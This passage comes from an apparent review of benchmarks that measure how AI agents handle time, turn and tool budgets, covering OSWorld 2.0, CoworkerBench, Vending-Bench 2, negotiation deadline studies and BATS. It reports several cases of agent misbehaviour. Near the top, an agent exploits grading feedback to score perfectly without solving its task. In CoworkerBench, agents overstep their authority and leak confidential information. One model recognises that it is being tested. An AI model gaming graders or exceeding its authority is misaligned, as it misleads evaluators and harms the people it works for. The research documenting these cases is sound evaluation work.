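where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. A rough fit to the six scores for Opus 4.8 in the table gives a ceiling of 54 or 55 and a t_mid of about 50 minutes. By that estimate, another twelve hours would add less than 2 points. But the same fit for GLM-5.1 gives a ceiling of around 60 or more, higher than that of Opus, although GLM-5.1 was 14 points behind after twelve hours. The formula can match the measured hours very well and still be a poor guide to what happens long afterwards. Zhu and colleagues likewise caution that S_max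 isn't an absolute upper bound.

Longer runs with feedback also give agents more chances to exploit the grading. While developing a fluid dynamics task, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent work out the hidden answers from the errors reported for more than 400 submissions. It scored a perfect 1.000 without solving the problem, while the best physics-based submission scored 0.165. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they saw such exploits, and limited how often agents could submit.

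### Steps and tokens on OSWorld 2.0

In *OSWorld 2.0*, a step is one round of looking at the screen and acting. Some agents can make several tool calls in one step, so it is closer to what other harnesses call a turn. These are averages per task with a limit of 500 steps:

| Agent | Tool calls allowed per step | Steps | Tool calls | Output tokens | Cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
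| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | $72.40 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 161 | 597 | 150,000 | $33.60 | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 318 | 318 | 150,500 | $35.80 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 95 | 150 | 37,100 | $25.50 | 13.0% |

When Opus 4.7 could make several calls per step, it averaged 597 calls, more than a 500-step limit would allow at one call each. It also completed more tasks, using almost the same number of output tokens.

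Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks, but it used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and cost nearly three times as much. Dividing the average cost by the completion rate gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8, $195 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7 with several calls per step. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were closer in partial credit (54.8% and 49.5%) than in completion rate, so Opus 4.8's main advantage was in finishing tasks that both models could partly do.

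GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. It averaged only 95 steps when it had 500 available, so fewer than a third of those runs can have reached 300. As on PostTrainBench, raising the limit reveals little when agents stop early, so the similar scores are weak evidence of a plateau. The AgentTime study tests longer runs more directly by asking agents to spend more time on OSWorld tasks.

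## CoworkerBench: deadlines on a simulated clock

The limits on PostTrainBench and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* run in real time, so an agent can lose part of its time when its provider is busy. A real clock causes more trouble when the task itself contains deadlines, such as a reply that a colleague needs by 10:00. In Gaia2, a benchmark where the world's clock runs while the model generates text, one model passed none of the time-sensitive scenarios, but it passed 34.4% of them when generation time didn't count. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which cites this result, instead advances its clock by 30 simulated seconds per turn for every model. Agents had far more time than they needed under this rule, but they still waited past deadlines and signed off hours before the end of the day.

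### A day in a simulated office

In each of CoworkerBench's 100 tasks, the agent works for one day at a small fictional company. The tasks cover 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing. The agent starts with only its position, its name and address, and a folder of standing material such as the firm's handbook. Its work is waiting in the inbox or arrives during the day by mail and chat. Language models play about five coworkers per task, each with their own goals and authority. The work is technically easy, but it is hard to know whose approval the agent needs, what it may tell a customer, and when to wait for someone else.

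In one task, the agent plays a financial analyst who owes the finance chief a set of slides by 16:00. The marketing chief wants the agent to declare a figure on the company's dashboard wrong before she writes to the chief executive at 10:00, and she presses it at 9:45. The colleague who knows how the dashboard calculates the figure is in a meeting until 11:00, when he explains that it is correct. Working faster doesn't help, because his answer comes an hour after her deadline. The agent fails if it tells her "Most likely yes" at 9:45.

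After the simulated day ends, another model grades the run against a list of checks, which are things the agent had to do or avoid. There are 566 checks across all tasks, and a run passes only if it meets every check for its task. Deadlines appear in these checks and in what coworkers write, but the software doesn't enforce them. When a 10:00 deadline passes, the agent can carry on as before and may not notice that it has missed anything.

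### How the clock moves

Suppose it is 9:00 and the agent needs a number from a colleague.

1. The agent takes a turn in which it reads two files and emails the colleague. The turn costs 30 seconds, however many tool calls it contains and however long the model took to generate it.
2. The colleague notices the email after a delay set by the task. The median delay is 12 minutes.
3. The agent asks to wait until something reaches it, and the clock jumps ahead. If the script has a manager write at 9:05, the agent gets that message at 9:05 and can act on it. Otherwise, the clock jumps to about 9:12.
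4. The colleague's model writes a reply. This takes no simulated time, so the agent receives it at the same instant.

Only the agent's calls advance the clock. If the provider takes ten real minutes to return a response, no simulated time passes. Delays from the coworkers' models don't use up the agent's time either, as they would under a real clock. The same calls at the same simulated times always trigger the same scripted events, although the coworkers' models generate most of the wording of their messages.

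The design can't represent a process that runs alongside the agent, such as a live meeting or a conversation between two colleagues that doesn't involve the agent.

### How many turns fit in a day

The median workday lasts eight hours. At 30 seconds a turn, an agent can take at most 8 × 60 × 2 = 960 turns, and fewer if it spends time waiting. In principle, the end of the day is therefore also a turn limit.

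In practice, it never acts as one, because the harness caps every run at 200 turns, which take only 100 simulated minutes. That cap stopped only six of the 5,947 graded runs. Depending on the model and its settings, agents averaged 16 to 67 turns, or 8 to 34 simulated minutes of work. The rest of the day passed while they waited or after they had signed off.

A deadline within the day can be tighter. Between the marketing chief's message at 9:45 and her 10:00 note, the analyst has at most 30 turns. With a typical reply delay of 12 minutes, it has time to get an answer from one colleague, but not to then get an answer to a follow-up question from another. In another task, an advertiser writes at 16:05 and needs an answer by 18:30. That allows 290 turns, more than the harness permits in the whole run, so an agent can miss this deadline only by letting time pass. Barres and colleagues accordingly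 attribute missed deadlines mainly to agents doing things in the wrong order or misjudging when to wait, and less to slowness.

The agent's system prompt doesn't mention that each turn adds 30 seconds to the simulated clock, or that the agent is limited to 200 turns. The agent can check the clock, but it would have to work out for itself how much time a turn adds. An agent that makes several calls in one turn gets more done per simulated minute, much as on OSWorld 2.0.

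Real time still matters a little. Each run has a two-hour limit on the real clock. Of the 21 runs that reached it, 18 failed. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort and GPT-6 Astra first ran with a one-hour limit, and Barres and colleagues reran the tasks on which a run had hit that limit without passing.

### Thinking is free within a turn

Advancing the clock by a fixed amount favours models that think for a long time before they act, because a turn with a thousand tokens of reasoning moves it no further than a turn with none. CoworkerBench can also add time for thinking, based on measured latency or output tokens, but Barres and colleagues leave both options off when they compare models, because either would give each model a different simulated day. Using latency would also make results depend on server speed again. Using tokens would avoid that, but tokenizers differ between models.

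Results at two levels of reasoning effort give some idea of what free thinking is worth. The simulated time in this table is the average number of turns multiplied by 30 seconds:

| Model | Effort | Reasoning tokens per turn | Turns per run | Simulated working time | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 0 | 22 | 11 min | 55.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest | 181 | 53 | 27 min | 68.2% |
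| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low | 144 | 18 | 9 min | 48.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest | 1,066 | 67 | 34 min | 57.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Low | 305 | 36 | 18 min | 48.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Highest | 1,121 | 37 | 19 min | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 47 | 16 | 8 min | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Highest | 908 | 47 | 24 min | 47.0% |

All four models did better at the higher effort, but only the gains of GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 were statistically significant. Both also took more than twice as many turns at that setting, and the extra turns did use simulated time. Gemini 4 Carbon comes closest to isolating the effect of longer reasoning, since it took the same number of turns at both settings but reasoned almost four times as much per turn at high effort. Its gain of 7.3 points could be due to chance. The amount of reasoning doesn't determine how the models rank, since GPT-6.2 Astra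 at low effort hardly reasoned at all and passed as often as Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

Advancing the simulated clock based on tokens might not change much either. Fable 5.2 at its highest effort produced roughly 100,000 output tokens per run. At a hypothetical rate of one simulated second per 50 output tokens, it would use about 34 minutes, the same as now. GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort would use about 7 minutes instead of 27. The fixed time increment therefore strongly favors Fable relative to Astra, but 34 minutes is still a small part of an eight-hour day. A different rate would matter mainly for short deadlines like the analyst's.

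The advantage the clock gives agents matters more when they are compared with people. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do some of the same workdays on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. A person who spent a minute reading an email used up eight simulated minutes, as much as 16 agent turns. Opus 5.5 at its highest effort worked for a median of 13.8 real minutes per run, which would have been 110 minutes on the people's clock. On eight tasks, people working alone met 39.6% of the checks and GPT-6.2 Astra met 79.1%. Part of that gap presumably comes from the clock and from the people being new to the company. Barres and colleagues call the human scores a floor.

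### Waiting too long and leaving early

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results. It passed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. Server speed can't explain this inconsistency, because it doesn't affect the simulated day. The tasks may be somewhat harder for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek 4.1 than for the other models, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of these three or Claude Fable 5.1 had failed.

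Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of the failed runs and classified what the agent had done wrong in each failed check. It put 6,228 failures down to the agents. Four of its categories concern timing:

| What the agent did | Failed checks |
|---|---|
| Waited past a known deadline | 573 |
| Signed off with work still coming in | 450 |
| Asked the right person, then acted before they could answer | 154 |
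| Prepared an answer or file but never sent it | 108 |

Together these make up about a fifth of the failures. In the first category, the agent typically set one long wait, or waited for someone else to write, and resumed after the deadline. The wait command makes this easy because it lets an agent skip hours in a single call, and an agent that waits for the next message will miss a deadline if nobody writes before then.

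Signing off early resembles the early stopping on PostTrainBench and AutoLab, where an agent that stops training a model early gives up possible improvements to work it has already submitted. But an agent that leaves the office at noon misses requests that haven't arrived yet. It can't tell from its finished tasks that the day's work is complete, because some of the work depends on messages that will come in the afternoon.

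More reasoning effort helped with both problems. Among the nine models run at two effort levels, failures in which the agent wasn't active when it needed to be (the first, second and fourth rows of the table) fell from 4.5 to 2.2 per 100 checks. This drop accounts for more than half of the total reduction in work left undone. The agents may have planned their waits better, or they may have checked in more often, since they also took more turns.

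Most of the other failures had little to do with the clock, and a later deadline would probably not have prevented them. Agents missed better options, offered customers things that someone else had to approve, or revealed confidential information while refusing to share it. Higher effort made no detectable difference to how often they overstepped their authority or leaked information.

### Vending-Bench: a year of simulated business

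*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an older benchmark, also lets the agent's actions move the clock, but it adds time for each tool call instead of each turn. It gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. Each call took 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours of simulated time, depending on the tool, and an agent could also skip to the next day. As on CoworkerBench, thinking took no simulated time, but grouping several calls into one turn would not save time.

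The original runs ended after 2,000 messages, not on a fixed date, so agents that used fewer messages per day got more days in business. The longest run, by o3-mini, lasted 222 days. A person who played for five hours got through 67 days and ended with $844 in cash and stock, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218. These totals cover different lengths of time, but even if all of Sonnet's runs had lasted 222 days, its profit would have averaged $7.74 a day, compared with $5.14 for the person.

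Agents also mishandled waiting on this clock. Backlund and Petersson found that o3-mini spent long periods advancing to the next day without restocking, so it paid the fee and sold nothing. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. When it couldn't stock the machine, it declared the business closed, and later tried to contact the FBI about the fees it was still paying.

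The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for one simulated year and scores the bank balance at the end. Every agent that stays solvent now gets the same amount of simulated time, but the number of messages varies from 3,000 to 6,000, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. The prompt includes the one-year deadline and a warning that unrealized profits don't count, so an agent that plans ahead should sell off its stock before the year ends.

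The latest balances come from three sources. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has the September results and the costs. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the November figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2. The benchmark's own leaderboard supplies the rest:

| Model | Average final balance | Model cost per run |
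|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

Gemini's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the ±$1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The balances exclude the cost of running the model. Deducting token costs would shrink Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from about $1,090 to $380.

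According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, almost four times Gemini's balance. The best-performing models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find suppliers with good prices. Fable 5.2, which came second to GPT-6.2 Astra on CoworkerBench, ranked twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元 reports that it recognized the test, remembered details from the original paper and suspected that its suppliers were fake. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid 40% more for the same goods.

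## Negotiation experiments on how a deadline is communicated

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract against a real clock. Unlike CoworkerBench's agents, they couldn't check the time. When the harness told the agents at every turn how many seconds were left, one model closed eight times as many deals, although its offers were no better. A vague message telling the agents to hurry led to even more deals.

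### A job contract in four to six minutes

One agent plays a hiring manager and the other plays a candidate. They have to agree on seven issues: salary, start date, location, vacation, training budget, the date of the first salary review and the start of insurance. Each agent has a private table of points for every option. Their interests are directly opposed on salary and location, but both want the largest training budget, and both can gain by trading concessions on some of the other issues. For example, an early start gives the manager 4,000 points and takes only 1,200 from the candidate. Either agent can walk away and take an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

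The agents take turns writing messages and can attach a structured offer to each one. The other agent can accept the offer, make a counter-offer or walk away. The negotiation also ends when time runs out, after 240, 300 or 360 seconds.

In the control condition, the agents learn the total time only from their opening instructions. In the countdown condition, they get the same instructions, and each message from the other side arrives with a line such as "137 seconds left". Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations per condition at each of the three deadlines.

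The clock runs while the model generates its response. The harness then deducts speaking time for the message at 150 words per minute, so a 100-word message takes another 40 seconds off the clock. The structured offer and the model's reasoning add no speaking time, but the real time spent generating them still counts. The instructions describe this deduction, so an agent could work out how long its messages take to speak, but it has no way to measure how long the provider's servers take to produce them.

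### What the countdown changed

The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT when the experiments began in November 2025. It closed 12 of 300 deals in the control condition and 97 of 300 with the countdown.

The negotiations were otherwise much the same. They averaged 627 words without the countdown and 634 with it, and the model did about as much reasoning per message. The first offer was worth 20,088 points to the two sides combined without the countdown and 20,046 with it, and the final offer was worth 19,476 and 19,454. Messages were slightly shorter with the countdown, which left room for 7.3 messages on average instead of 6.7.

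The countdown mainly led agents to accept more offers. Sehgal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 4,195 offers, controlling for the deadline and each offer's value to the recipient. The countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.4. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient multiplied them by 2.0, so the countdown had about the same effect as adding 2,650 points to the offer's value.

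Sehgal and colleagues also repeated the experiment without the charge for speaking, using shorter limits. These are the deals closed by GPT-5.1-chat-latest, out of 100:

| Time limit | Charge for speaking | Control | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | Yes | 0 | 8 |
| 300 seconds | Yes | 1 | 33 |
| 360 seconds | Yes | 11 | 56 |
| 15 seconds | No | 0 | 3 |
| 30 seconds | No | 1 | 84 |
| 60 seconds | No | 83 | 96 |
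| 120 to 360 seconds | No | 100 | 100 |

With the charge, a countdown helped more than an extra minute did. The model closed 33 deals in 300 seconds with a countdown and 11 in 360 seconds without one. Without the charge, the countdown's effect depended heavily on the limit. It made a difference of 83 percentage points at 30 seconds, but an evaluator who had tested only 15 or 120 seconds would have concluded that a countdown makes almost no difference, because hardly any pair could finish in 15 seconds and every pair finished in 120.

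The countdown also helped in a second scenario, in which a start-up negotiates eight issues with an animator, but deals were rare. At limits of 360, 420 and 480 seconds, the model reached a deal in none of 300 negotiations without a countdown and in 12 with one. At 240 and 300 seconds, it reached no deals in either condition.

### Turn limits on the same task

When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit on turns, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed between 98% and 100% of job contract deals at every limit from five to nine turns. Under the time limit, the control agents had exchanged nearly seven messages on average and almost always failed to agree.

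Sehgal and colleagues call this a diagnostic contrast, not a matched comparison. The contrast shows that the model can reach an agreement in very few turns, so its failures under the time limit can't come only from poor bargaining. But a turn limit doesn't penalize long messages or slow servers, so a number of turns can be equivalent to 300 seconds only if the length and speed of each message are fixed.

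Turn limits can still be roughly converted to seconds. The control negotiations averaged 251 seconds of speech, and the average limit was 300 seconds, which leaves about 7 seconds to generate each message. Five messages of the usual length would take about 186 seconds to speak and 35 to generate, or 221 seconds. A five-turn deal would just fit within the 240-second limit, under which the control agents closed no deals. This assumes that messages are not longer under a turn limit than under a time limit.

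Even agents with a countdown closed far fewer deals than agents with a turn limit. One likely reason is that an agent with 137 seconds left has to work out how many messages that allows. At about 44 seconds per message, there is time for three more, including the other side's. An agent with a turn limit can tell how many remain by counting the messages so far.

Other evidence suggests that models follow the number of turns more readily than the passage of time. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) tested people and models on a simplified version of the card game The Mind. Two players must lay down their cards in ascending order without communicating, so each must infer from the other's silence whether to play or wait. Text-based models can't experience the silence, so the researchers prompted them at regular simulated intervals,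 stating how much time had passed and asking whether to wait or play.

Shortening the interval from one second to a half or a quarter of a second often changed how long a player waited, though it should not have. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may have been responding to the number of prompts instead of the stated time. Larger models were less affected. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, was tested only at one-second intervals, so the comparison doesn't show whether it has the same problem.

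### Vague urgency, reminders and self-tracking

A countdown does two things at once: it tells the agent how much time is left, and it brings up the deadline again at every turn. Sehgal and colleagues tried to separate these effects with three other messages:

| Condition | What the agent gets after the opening instructions | Information about time left |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | None |
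| Countdown | The seconds left, at every turn | Exact |
| Urgency cue | "Deadline approaching—act with urgency", at every turn | None |
| Reminder | The original total, such as 300 seconds, at every turn | None |
| Self-tracking | An instruction to estimate the time elapsed and remaining before acting | The agent's own estimate |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed the most deals with the urgency cue, fewer with the countdown, and the fewest in the control condition. The difference between the cue and the countdown was statistically significant at the 360-second deadline and across all deadlines combined. The cue was misleading at first, because it announced an approaching deadline even when most of the time remained. Evidently, a push to settle was enough to make the model close more deals, even without knowing the time.

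This result makes the original experiment harder to interpret. An early version of the paper concluded from the countdown's success that models fail to track time internally. The revised version draws a more cautious conclusion, because an agent could track time perfectly and still not act on it until something in the conversation prompts it to.

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether repeatedly mentioning the deadline is enough, using GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1-chat-latest and GPT-5-mini in 100 negotiations per model at each deadline. The reminder didn't consistently reproduce the countdown's benefits. It gives the same total, such as 300 seconds, at the last turn as at the first, so an agent gets no new reason to settle. The urgency cue, by contrast, recommends a course of action.

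The researchers tested self-tracking on the same three models, and it helped or hurt depending on the model. The instruction gives a formula that estimates time only from the words in the messages. In the original experiment, speech accounted for about 84% of the available time with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but only about half with GPT-5-mini, which spent much longer reasoning. If those proportions still held, a GPT-5-mini agent could apply the formula perfectly and still estimate that it had about twice as long as it did. Writing out the estimates may also have used some of the time.

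Sehgal and colleagues ran the reminder and self-tracking tests in May 2026, several months after the original experiments. They repeated the control and countdown conditions alongside each test because the models' deal rates had changed. They also tried to include Qwen3-8B, but the company that originally served it no longer offered the same version. With a replacement, neither the control nor the countdown results matched the earlier ones, so the researchers left the model out. A benchmark that runs in real time is hard to repeat later, even with a model whose weights are public.

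### Results for ten model set-ups

Sehgal and colleagues repeated the main experiment with other models and reasoning settings. The number of messages and the speaking time come from the control condition, and the deal rates average the three deadlines:

| Set-up | Messages per negotiation | Speaking time per message | Control | Countdown | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 42 s | 44.7% | 72.0% | Yes |
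| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 6.7 | 37 s | 4.0% | 32.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 7.7 | 19 s | 31.3% | 31.7% | No |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.8 | 39 s | 12.3% | 26.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 3.3 | 61 s | 0.0% | 3.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 57 s | 1.0% | 3.3% | No |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 1.9 | 19 s | 0.0% | 3.0% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 86 s | 0.3% | 2.7% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 3.2 | 57 s | 0.0% | 1.3% | No |
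| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9 | 83 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | No |

Only five of the ten comparisons were significant after correcting for testing several models. In two of these five, the deal rate rose from zero to less than 4%, so the evidence for a large effect comes from three OpenAI models. Qwen3-8B without reasoning closed about the same number of deals overall in both conditions. At 300 seconds it closed fewer with the countdown (27 against 39), though that could be chance.

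Scores near zero are weak evidence of how a model handles deadlines. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have failed mainly because it lacked bargaining skill, but the length of its messages may be a simpler explanation. Without reasoning, Sonnet's messages took an average of 83 seconds to speak, so a pair of agents exchanged only about three before time ran out. GPT-5.1 was just as wordy and did almost as badly. Even a model that negotiates very well could fail to settle seven issues in three messages. Sehgal and colleagues report turn-limit results only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. Running the same test on Sonnet would show whether it can make a deal when long messages don't use up the time available.

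Slow reasoning had a similar effect. Qwen3-8B with reasoning wrote short messages but generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens before each one. Its negotiations contained only 37 seconds of speech on average, so generating text must have taken most of the time. Agents exchanged fewer than two messages on average, but a deal requires at least an offer and an acceptance. On a faster server, the same model would have had more turns.

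*Realtime-Bench* (2026) separates reasoning from server speed more directly by running 50 game and web tasks under three clocks: one that runs in real time, one that pauses, and one that advances with the number of tokens used. The best of 12 models succeeded on 44.0% of the tasks in real time. Substantial gaps remained when server speed no longer affected how much time a model used, and more reasoning effort had mixed effects under time pressure.

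Sehgal and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how many deals people would close in the same 240 to 360 seconds. Earlier research on people, which they cite, found that negotiators concede more and tend to settle as a deadline approaches. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models on a different task, a video game in which one player sees a bomb that displays the time left and the other has the manual for defusing it. Nine of ten pairs of people defused an entry-level bomb, but none of the models did so in real time.

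The models in that game still struggled with the simplest bombs when Parekh and colleagues removed the time pressure. When there was time pressure, the models mentioned it in their messages, but it didn't noticeably change their behaviour. A visible countdown may therefore help only if the agent already knows how to do the task and mainly needs to decide when to stop, as in the job negotiation.

All the negotiations last only minutes, and the models date from 2025. An agent that misjudges seconds in a conversation may do better or worse over a whole day's work, which *AgentTime* (2026) examines. The BATS and Timely Machine studies test another kind of feedback by telling agents how much of their budget remains.

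### Better judgment or more readiness to accept

In the regression, agents with a countdown were more likely to accept an offer of a given value. Accepting more readily was usually the better choice in this game. The payoff tables imply that a complete contract is worth between 11,725 and 23,800 points to the two sides together, while their outside offers total only 9,000. The average final offer was worth over 19,000, so most pairs that ran out of time missed an agreement that could have left both better off.

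Some contracts are still worth refusing, because a candidate who gave the manager its first choice on every issue would receive only 3,000 points, less than its outside offer. The average combined payoff doesn't show how often agents accepted deals worse than their outside offer. The agents did respond to the value of an offer, but the regression doesn't test whether the countdown made them less selective. It also leaves out how much time remained when each offer arrived, which matters because accepting a mediocre offer can be sensible with ten seconds left but may be a mistake with four minutes left.

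The urgency cue raised the deal rate, but this counts against the more flattering interpretation, that agents judged the deadline well. Good judgment means holding out while there is time and settling when there isn't, and the cue gave agents no way to tell which situation they were in. It worked because the limits were so tight that settling early was nearly always better than running out of time. With a limit of an hour, the same cue might lead agents to accept poor offers unnecessarily.

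Qwen3-8B's results show another weakness of counting deals. Without reasoning, the model closed nearly a third of its deals, but the average combined value of its final offers was 9,108 points in the control condition and 6,457 with the countdown, both below the minimum for a complete contract. If missing terms count as zero, at least 45% of the final offers in the countdown condition must have been incomplete or empty.

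*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the quality of a deal separately from whether one is reached. Agents negotiate a single price with a simulated buyer or seller over a limited number of rounds, with no real-time clock. Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreement in 99.3% of the negotiations where a deal was possible and captured 69% of the available gain. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed slightly more often, in 99.9%, but captured only 52%. A simple script that gave up 30% of its remaining room at every offer also agreed 99.9% of the time and captured 39%. GPT-5.1-chat-latest could therefore have bargained quite poorly despite its near-perfect deal rates under turn limits.

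Zhang and colleagues also included 600 negotiations per model in which no price could benefit both sides, so any agreement was an error. Twelve of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other agreed about once. Running those negotiations with a countdown or an urgency cue would show whether time pressure leads agents to accept deals they would otherwise refuse.

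## BATS and Timely Machine: agents that are told their remaining budget

In the job negotiations, a countdown mainly made agents more willing to settle. An agent with a budget of web searches has more to decide, such as how widely to search and whether to check an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, showed agents a running count of their remaining tool calls. The count helped most when calls were scarce. Under a cap of 50 calls, a coding agent solved 55.4% of its tasks with the count and 36.8% without it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, instead set deadlines in seconds and trained a model to meet them. Their training reward is higher when a correct answer takes longer, which could teach a model to waste time.

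### A running count of tool calls

Most of Liu and colleagues' agents answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each tool has its own cap, usually 100 uses per question, and a batch of five search queries counts as five uses. The run ends when the agent answers or reaches either cap.

Budget Tracker, the simpler of their two methods, adds a line after every tool result with the number of uses spent and left. The agent's opening instructions also recommend a strategy for each level:

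| Budget left | Searches | Pages to open |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries at once | Up to 2 or 3 |
| 30 to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 |
| 10 to 30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 |
| Under 10% | 1 query or page in total, only if essential | |

Agents with the tracker therefore get advice as well as a count, and a comparison with ordinary agents can't separate the two.

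With caps of 100, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three search benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. These caps hardly constrained the agents. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, Gemini 2.5 Pro without the tracker averaged 14 searches per question whether its cap was 30 or 100. As on PostTrainBench, the agent stopped early, so a larger budget did little to help it.

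The gains were larger on two other kinds of task, especially under tight caps:

| Task and model | Cap on calls | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| τ²-bench (customer service), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| τ²-bench (customer service), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
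| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent without the tracker used an average of 46 of its 50 calls, which means many runs must have reached the cutoff. The agent with the tracker used about as many calls but fixed far more bugs, presumably because the tracker helped it stop exploring in time to submit a repair. Adding the tracker helped more than allowing ten extra calls, since the agent without it fixed only 53.2% with a cap of 60.

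### Planning and checking in BATS

BATS, short for Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling, adds planning and checking to the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones that can lead to candidate answers and narrow ones that are only useful for checking those answers. It keeps a tree-shaped checklist of steps, records how much of the budget each step used, and adds or drops branches depending on how much is left.

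When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks it against every clue. If all the clues fit, the answer counts as verified. If a few remain unconfirmed, the agent continues on the same path, provided the path looks sound and the budget allows it. Otherwise it switches to a new plan. Even after verifying an answer, BATS uses any remaining budget to start another attempt, and a model picks the best answer at the end.

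With Gemini 2.5 Pro and caps of 100, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent. It also led by 46.0% to 31.5% on a Chinese version and by 27.0% to 20.5% on search questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Both agents had the same caps, but on BrowseComp BATS made 87 searches per question at a cost of about $1.10, while the ordinary agent made 14 for about 10 cents.

Liu and colleagues also tested BATS with parts removed. Of its 12-point gain on BrowseComp, the tracker accounts for 2.0 points, planning and checking for 4.1, and the extra attempts after a verified answer for 5.9. Most of the gain therefore came from procedures that used budget the agent would otherwise have left unused. They used it better than simple repetition did, since BATS also beat a majority vote over repeated ordinary runs with the same number of tool calls.

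### Fast and slow tools under one deadline

A cap on calls treats a one-second tool and a one-minute tool alike. Ma and colleagues argue that agents should plan around elapsed time, which over N steps is

t_all = Σ (t_gen,i + t_tool,i),

where t_gen,i is the time the model takes to generate its text at step i and t_tool,i is the time its tool takes. Without tools, the total depends mainly on the number of tokens. With slow tools, a token budget no longer fixes the running time.

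Here is an invented example. An agent has 120 seconds and generates 50 tokens per second. Before each tool call, it can write either 200 tokens, which takes 4 seconds, or 700 tokens, which takes 14. It completes this many steps:

| Reasoning before each call | Fast tool (1 second) | Slow tool (26 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Short (4 seconds) | 24 | 4 |
| Long (14 seconds) | 8 | 3 |

Longer reasoning reduces the number of steps the agent can take by two thirds with the fast tool, but by only a quarter with the slow one. A token budget would not show this difference because it doesn't count the time tools take. The 24 short steps use 4,800 tokens with either tool, but they take two minutes with the fast tool and would take twelve with the slow one.

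Ma and colleagues found a similar effect with six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four text adventure games. They ran every model on the same hardware and delayed each action by zero or about 2, 10 or 50 seconds. With no delay and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the two larger ones on the game *Detective* because it could make more moves. With 50-second delays, the largest model did best on all four games. The three smallest models did worse than the larger ones at every delay, despite being faster.

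### A reward for using the time

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Timely-Eval, combines these games with four machine-learning tasks and three sets of mathematics and science questions. On the questions, the time limit is 0.75, 1, 2 or 3 times what the same model took without a limit, and a late answer counts as wrong. This tests whether a model can change its pace, but it also gives slower models more time. Like the agents on PostTrainBench, the model has to call a timer to find out how much time has passed.

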